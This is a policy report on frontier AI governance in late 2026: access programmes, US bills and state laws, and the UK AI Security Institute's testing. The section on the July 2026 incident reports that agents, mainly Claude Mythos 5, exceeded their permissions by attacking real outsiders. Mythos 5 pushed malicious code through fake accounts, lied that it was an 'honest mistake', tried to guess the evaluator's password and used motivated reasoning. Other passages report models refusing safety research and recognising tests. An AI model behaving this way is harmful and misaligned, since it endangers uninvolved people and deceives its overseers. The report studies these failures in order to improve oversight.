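Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." She was right that there was no settled process, since the agencies did not finish their review framework until August. The restriction was temporary, and OpenAI's current rules list GPT-5.6 Sol among the models ordinary customers can use with standard safeguards.

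Three weeks after the announcement, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that government officials were now choosing which companies and other organizations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official responded that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, connected the change to GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had announced that week.

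The official's denial may be literally true, because approving a model's users is different from approving its release. But it fits poorly with what Lutnick wrote around the end of June, when the controls on Anthropic ended. He said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI had also announced that the administration was approving Sol's customers.

The evidence for a wider takeover is weaker. It rests on CNBC's two unnamed sources, and the companies' current rules only partly support their account. Anthropic mentions the government's involvement in Specialized Access but not in the two lower tiers, and OpenAI does not mention government approval in its rules for Daybreak. Officials may still informally influence who gets access in those cases. The published rules suggest that in December the companies were vetting most applicants themselves, with the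 government concentrating on the most dangerous uses.

### The trusted-partner list

Executive Order 14409 lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" to use a covered model before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that by September many companies wanted to become trusted partners but could not find out how the programme worked.

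The administration does not appear to have published the number of partners, their names or the criteria for choosing them. In October the Federation of American Scientists wrote that without established criteria nobody could properly assess an organisation's eligibility. It is unclear whether the government keeps one standing list or approves a new one for each model. A standing list would give its members a lasting advantage. Separate lists would let officials match users to the model, for instance by choosing browser makers for a model that is good at attacking browsers, but applicants would have to compete again at every release.

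The first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol and the organisations on Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 may have been the first trusted partners in practice, but officials chose both groups before the framework existed.

### The autumn releases

In August OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, after safety tests showed hacking abilities that the company classed as critical. It later released Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to ordinary customers with standard safeguards. Members of Daybreak Blue get the same version of GPT-6.2 Astra as the public, and only members of Red get fewer refusals. Blue members do get fewer refusals on some weaker models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

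GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has tighter limits. By OpenAI's figures, it wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the Critical rating for hacking and made it available at first to a select group within Daybreak Red. OpenAI plans to extend access to the rest of the tier. It approves each organisation for this model separately, and members can connect only from internet addresses they have registered.

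Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale on 9 November and invited organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes. In June, officials had approved the first customers for a general-purpose model one by one, but neither release followed that process. GPT-6 Cyber is far better at writing exploits than Sol, yet OpenAI's rules describe approval for it as the company's own decision.

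The government may have influenced all of these releases beforehand. Anthropic had promised officials early access to models that significantly advanced the frontier, and the 30-day review was in place by then. But customers cannot tell from the companies' access rules whether the agencies reviewed Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether trusted partners used either model first. The more open launches could mean that officials were satisfied with the safeguards, or that they had settled their objections in private.

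### A water utility applies

Suppose a water utility in a mid-sized American town has three security employees. They want help checking a long list of reported flaws, and they want to know whether an attacker could reach the computers that control the pumps.

For the first job, the utility can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. The owner of its Claude account submits the application, proves the utility's identity and describes the team's work. The utility must also attest that staff sign in with more than a password and that, at least every seven days, it replaces the keys its programs use to reach Claude. From 15 December, it will need phishing-resistant sign-in and can no longer use long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. If approved, the team can ask Mythos 5.2 which of the reported flaws are real and how urgently each needs fixing.

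Testing the pump controls would be harder. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, and a utility with three security employees is unlikely to have a dedicated attack team. In its rules, Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. That firm would then need a second approval to work for clients. Its staff would run Mythos and give the utility a report, so the utility would not use the model itself.

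OpenAI would ask similar questions about the utility's identity, its security work and the account it planned to use. If OpenAI accepted the team into Daybreak Blue, the team would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. The utility might also apply for some of the $1 billion in credits that OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders. For the pump test, it would need access to Red or help from one of the consulting and security firms in OpenAI's partner programme, which OpenAI says include Accenture, IBM and NCC Group.

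The government route has no application form. Under the order, officials and the developer choose the partners together, so the utility could ask either to nominate it. It would not know what to prove, which security controls to install or how long to wait. If officials passed it over, it might never learn that they had considered it. If it were chosen, it would get the model some weeks before everyone else, but its team of three is already behind on repairs and would struggle to use that time.

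A small utility may therefore gain more from finished products than from direct access to a model. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, but the customer cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic argues that this is much safer because malicious users cannot steer a model they have no way to prompt directly. But the scan covers only code that the utility owns, and most of the software that runs its pumps probably belongs to a supplier.

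### A head start for defenders

The main argument for restricting these models is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them. Glasswing has produced some evidence for this. By the project's first update, its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A hospital without access to Mythos also benefits, because it receives the repairs when it updates its browser.

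But finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models find. A longer head start would help organisations that have enough engineers to write and install patches, but open-weight models are only months behind. The number of flaws found also does not show how many attacks the project prevented, since some of those flaws might have gone undiscovered for years.

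The same head start gives some companies a commercial advantage. Amazon, whose cloud business was one of Glasswing's first partners, is a large investor in Anthropic. Much of the internet also depends on Amazon's systems, so there was a good security reason to include it. Two other launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller rivals had to wait. OpenAI argued in June that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", although it has since restricted GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. It would presumably answer that the model's offensive capabilities require a gradual release.

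When the government chooses who gets access, it could also favour companies for political reasons. No public evidence shows that officials admitted or excluded anyone on those grounds, but the names and criteria are secret, so a rejected company could not tell a political decision from a technical one. The government could also gain a financial interest in the developers whose early customers it chooses. Over the summer, OpenAI was reportedly considering a proposal under which it and other developers would each give the government a stake, 5% in OpenAI's case.

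To join Anthropic's programme, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year of business registration and a recent client reference or similar document. Some small firms can meet these conditions, but a new firm cannot, however skilled its founders are. Both companies limit independent experts to the defensive tiers, with a few exceptions at OpenAI, even though people who hunt flaws for rewards often work alone. Looser rules would help them, but would also make it easier for a criminal to pose as a consultant. Stan reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the White House's August briefing on the framework.

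Foreign defenders depend on decisions made in the United States. Anthropic accepts foreign passports and identity cards, and Glasswing had members in more than fifteen countries by June. But a foreign electric utility seeking Specialized Access would have to go through a review involving the US government, which might weigh its own interests against the utility's need.

Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but its rules do not provide for outside review of the decision. It can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but in December it was still deciding admissions itself.

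An organisation that one developer turns down can still apply to the other. If the government keeps a single list, a refusal could shut an organisation out of early access to every covered model, and the executive order gives it no right to challenge the refusal in court.

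## US bills and state laws that would go further

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to submit models for government testing before release.

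### What only Congress can supply

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. It can bind a private company only by using a power that Congress has granted. President Biden's reporting rule relied on a 1950 law about defence production, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on export control law. Congress did not design either law to govern the release of AI models.

A new statute could require every large developer to submit its models, whereas Executive Order 14409 covers only volunteers and disclaims any licensing requirement. It could also give a named official the power to block a release, specify the evidence that official would need, and let the developer ask a judge to review a refusal. Congress could include new funding in the statute. The order relies on funds the agencies already had, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not make clear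 what resources the benchmarking will get.

Proposals for licensing date back to at least 2023, when Sen. Richard Blumenthal published a framework that would have made companies building models such as GPT-4 register with an independent oversight body, with pre-deployment testing as a condition of a licence. That September, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme security risks from such models, according to the findings of a later bill. OpenAI supported licensing at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government then turned against regulation and a narrower consensus formed around published safety frameworks. Stronger proposals returned to Congress after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

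### The FRONTIER Act and its revisions

In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and required developers to undergo audits by private "independent verification organisations" that CAISI licensed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation. It also quotes NetChoice, a technology industry group, warning that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk.

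The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its override was so broad that the bill as written would do more harm than good.

Obernolte introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. Its duties would depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and receive incident reports, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The office would have 180 days to write rules on what a company's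 safety framework must contain and how auditors get a licence. Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June draft had left out deception.

Trahan revised the bill again in November. It now sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more capable successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might struggle to predict what would get its model blocked.

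Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Supporters had promoted the July version as a replacement for a "fifty-state patchwork", so the removal of the override may be why he has not joined.

### Approval, or testers inside the company

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As in the FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would do the testing and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee them.

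If a company needs approval to release a model, the model stays unreleased until officials act, whereas if officials only have the power to block, the company can release it unless they intervene. Under an approval requirement, the developer therefore has to persuade officials, in practice, that the model is safe enough. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would at least replace private requests with a legal requirement.

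The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the bill had been law, evaluators might have examined the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

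The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages. It would let CAISI require companies to observe limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, presumably including computing power. Hashim and colleagues argue that this, together with a power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Neither of the other two bills addresses the pace of development so directly.

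Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary would get an emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as "targeted" and reserves it for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is a higher bar than for an ordinary refusal, which makes sense because officials could use the power before the standards exist.

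In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a narrower emergency power. His bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

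### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

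Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and show an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

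The June dispute over Fable 5 helps explain the design. Under it, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that Amazon's technique created an imminent catastrophe, and would probably have lost, because Anthropic reported the same results from weaker models. The safeguard would obviously appeal to Anthropic, which had no hearing before the shutdown. But the same procedure would apply to a model that really was dangerous, and officials often cannot show that harm is imminent until someone has begun to misuse a model. By then, a test before release has lost much of its value.

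The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress. Hashim says the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the July FRONTIER Act does. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

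| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a release | State laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification organisations | Power to block | Stronger laws survive | Released in November |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Release needs approval | Stronger laws survive | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary may block; emergency orders | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |
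| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a court | Overrides frontier AI laws | Under revision |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

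Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026.

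The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws turn promises like those companies made at Seoul into legal duties, but the companies still write the frameworks. California can read a developer's policy and punish the company for breaking it, but if that policy allows the release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the state cannot use SB 53 to stop the release.

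The reporting rules also have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that state-law definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that escaped its test environment without causing such harm might not count, unless it had deceived its developer to evade controls. The July FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without mentioning injury, so officials would probably learn of more near misses under it.

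How much these laws achieve will depend partly on how states enforce them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. California may also go further. Hashim and colleagues reported that in November the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. An override like the one in Anthropic's draft could prevent such measures from taking effect.

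### Should approval be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory rules argue that companies should not decide whether their own products are safe. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight, and argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compared the situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media and wanted a law requiring independent monitoring of every company.

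A statute could also set clearer rules for powers the government already uses. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the administration's unpublished framework covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments. Congress could settle these questions in public. But the letter's demands for standards and audits do not by themselves require approval before every release, so they support SAFE AI at least as well as they support MONITOR.

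Delay is the most concrete objection to approval. If open-weight models stay about four months behind in hacking, as GLM-5.2 was in July, a three-month review would leave the approved model on sale for only about a month before anyone could download something comparable. Defenders without early access would spend most of those four months waiting for the review to end. SAFE AI could reduce the delay, because evaluators inside a company can begin work before the model is finished. A fixed deadline would also help, but Congress would have to decide whether a company could release its model automatically if officials missed the deadline.

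Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to measure. An established developer can more easily afford lawyers and a long review than a new competitor can, so it has a reason to welcome licensing. Limiting the rules to the largest developers reduces this problem. Private testers create another, because they depend on developers for business and so have reason not to upset them. Licensing the testers would let a regulator remove the worst ones, but the rest would still depend on developers for work.

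Politicians could also misuse an approval system. An official could punish a company by leaving its application unanswered, without having to invent a danger. The administration's conflict with Anthropic makes this a real concern. Written criteria, a deadline and court review would offer some protection. Anthropic's draft is right to include a judge, even if it makes the government's task too hard.

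The government's capacity may matter more than any of these bills or laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that an approval requirement can constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow. With $10 million a year, the centre would probably have to keep developers waiting or approve models it had barely examined. The institute adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. Government testing would also be affordable if the Federation of American Scientists' cost estimate for classified testing is right.

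The case for compulsory testing is therefore stronger than the case for compulsory approval, at least until the testers have enough staff to keep up. Requiring developers to submit their models would cover those who decline the voluntary review, and a separate power to block releases would let officials act on a serious finding. A shortage of testers would then weaken scrutiny but would not hold up every release. Supporters of compulsory approval can fairly reply that weaker scrutiny is what they fear, especially for open-weight models.

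### The next Congress

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

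Those majorities are still short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump. Republican support therefore matters, and only SAFE AI among the three main bills has a Republican sponsor. Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has left open the possibility of a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Even if Congress passed SAFE AI in mid-2027, most of its provisions would not take effect until around the end of 2028.

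## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom also tests frontier models without a law requiring developers to submit them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does the testing. AISI cannot demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. It has far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

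### A well-funded institute without legal powers

In 2025 AISI had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. This funding lets AISI build its own test networks and compete with developers for researchers.

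In February 2025, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it towards crime and national security. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. A joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, studies how criminals misuse AI.

Developers give AISI their models by agreement. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by UK AISI, calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Google DeepMind extended its partnership with the institute in December 2025, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Microsoft had signed an agreement with AISI similar to its new one with CAISI.

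In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November that the law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill. Submission was still voluntary in September 2026, so AISI had no legal means of making Anthropic submit a model it withheld that month.

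### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests hacking partly with short puzzles, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data called a flag. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like those of a real organisation. On a range, a model has to find the machines, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and recover from its mistakes, often over many hours. A model that is good at each of these tasks can still fail to combine them into an attack.

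The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published the week after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, shows why the difference between puzzles and ranges matters. On the puzzles, Mythos Preview was not much better than other recent models. It solved 73% of those at expert level, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The range was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, of the kind that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

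These results gave Anthropic's claims some independent support, especially its claim that the model could combine separate skills into a complete attack. As with Kimi K3, they are weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, because nobody was defending the network. Mythos Preview failed on the imitation industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office network first, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

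By the time of the Kimi K3 test in July, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The two tests may have differed in details such as how much computing power each model could use. No model had finished the range before April, but it was becoming too easy by July, and AISI was trying out a new one that month.

### Biology and safeguards

In chemistry and biology, AISI asks models to plan experiments and diagnose why experiments failed, then compares their answers with those of specialists. It also studies whether models help people who lack training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from its genetic material with an AI model and the internet as with the internet alone. A novice would still have to carry out the plan in a laboratory.

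AISI also tests whether models pursue the goals they have been given. In one study, it placed four models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found no confirmed cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

Much of AISI's influence on developers comes from its attacks on safeguards, such as those that led OpenAI to strengthen GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in summer 2025. For that work, which focused on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers internal policy guidance, its monitoring models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, according to CyberScoop. This access let them see which part of the system caught an attack and which missed it.

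The time an attack takes is a rough measure of a safeguard's strength. The trends report compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. This is a large improvement, but a determined group could still spend that long, and once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it.

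Claude Fable 5's safeguards held up less well when AISI attacked them before launch, but Anthropic still released the model in June 2026. The institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak but did not find one. AISI's success on longer autonomous tasks was more serious than its success on single exchanges, because an attack like the one on the corporate network takes dozens of steps, and one forbidden answer would be of little use to an attacker.

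### What AISI publishes

AISI has published more about named American models than CAISI has. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview, for example, gave scores and described the limits of the test. AISI also publishes research methods, summaries of trends and, since August 2026, detailed accounts of its own mistakes.

AISI generally keeps working jailbreaks and the most sensitive test material private. The two institutes also send many findings directly to the developer, and the public learns of them months later, if at all. Since no law requires AISI to announce which models it has tested, outsiders often depend on the developer's own safety report. The developer can describe a test in one sentence, without saying how many days AISI had or which safeguards were on.

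### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been attacking people who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, according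 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst case. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the target will later install, and chose a GitHub project whose maintainer had no connection with the test.

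Mythos 5 created an account, submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainer to ask for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model used a fake account to make the code look safe. It called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert.

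The agents also affected one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. This was a security failure and makes the test results less reliable, because AISI treated each run as a separate attempt.

Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement that no agent tried to attack the institute's systems, unless AISI regards the computer as part of the exercise.

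### Explaining the attack

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some instructions also mistakenly prohibited access to the network that an agent needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 got these faulty instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of them. But these errors do not fully explain the agents' behavior, since in some runs they targeted outsiders even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

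The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. AISI correctly said that such settings had been common among evaluators, but that is not very reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator's environment had given them internet access by mistake.

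Anthropic first said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In its October assessment, Anthropic judged the model more harshly and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also pointed out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models had been off. Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

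Both organisations wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was attacking real people. During the test it had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). When an agent works for a long time, software condenses its earlier work into a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was live. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses to its actions.

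After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section with instructions not to attack, and the model still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it carry on. This also makes oversight harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

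Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models are cautious because they recognise a test. Opus 5.5 mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it, which is some evidence for AISI's doubt. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated.

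### Safer tests

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and Anthropic says that open access is no longer standard there. The institute is adding finer network controls to its ranges and software that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It is also checking that each task can be solved within the rules. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated the principle behind these changes, that a test environment must keep models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

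AISI also checked earlier tests for cases it might have missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 test records containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI and Anthropic are sharing the incident records with METR, an independent evaluator, which will do its own review.

The new controls may make some tests less realistic. A criminal would let a model download tools and look up recently published flaws, so a model tested without internet access may appear less capable than it would be in an attack. AISI could reduce this problem by copying useful tools and websites onto an isolated network, but its staff would have to guess in advance what a model might need. The incident showed that giving models internet access during tests can endanger people who did not agree to take part.

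### Washington's request

AISI was still investigating the incident when it began to lose access to new models. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

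A US official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its country's systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not always prevented AISI from testing before launch, since the institute had attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the days before the model's release in June. The US could go first and still leave AISI time to test if the developer sent the model early enough.

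There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies go first. If a model can break into widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of a leak. AISI's loss of control over its agents in July would have been a more specific reason for caution, but the official's reported explanation did not mention it.

A delay at AISI also hurts the United States. AISI has built much of the equipment for testing long attacks, and AISI and its US counterpart can reach different results, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. If AISI receives a model only a few days before launch, or after it, the developer has less chance to fix the problems AISI finds.

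The White House soon changed its position, according to the Telegraph, which reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters noted in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) that neither company nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented on the report. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

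### Which autumn models AISI tested

On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these launches, but neither company had confirmed whether it had withheld the models from AISI.

| Release | Launch | Did AISI test it before launch? |
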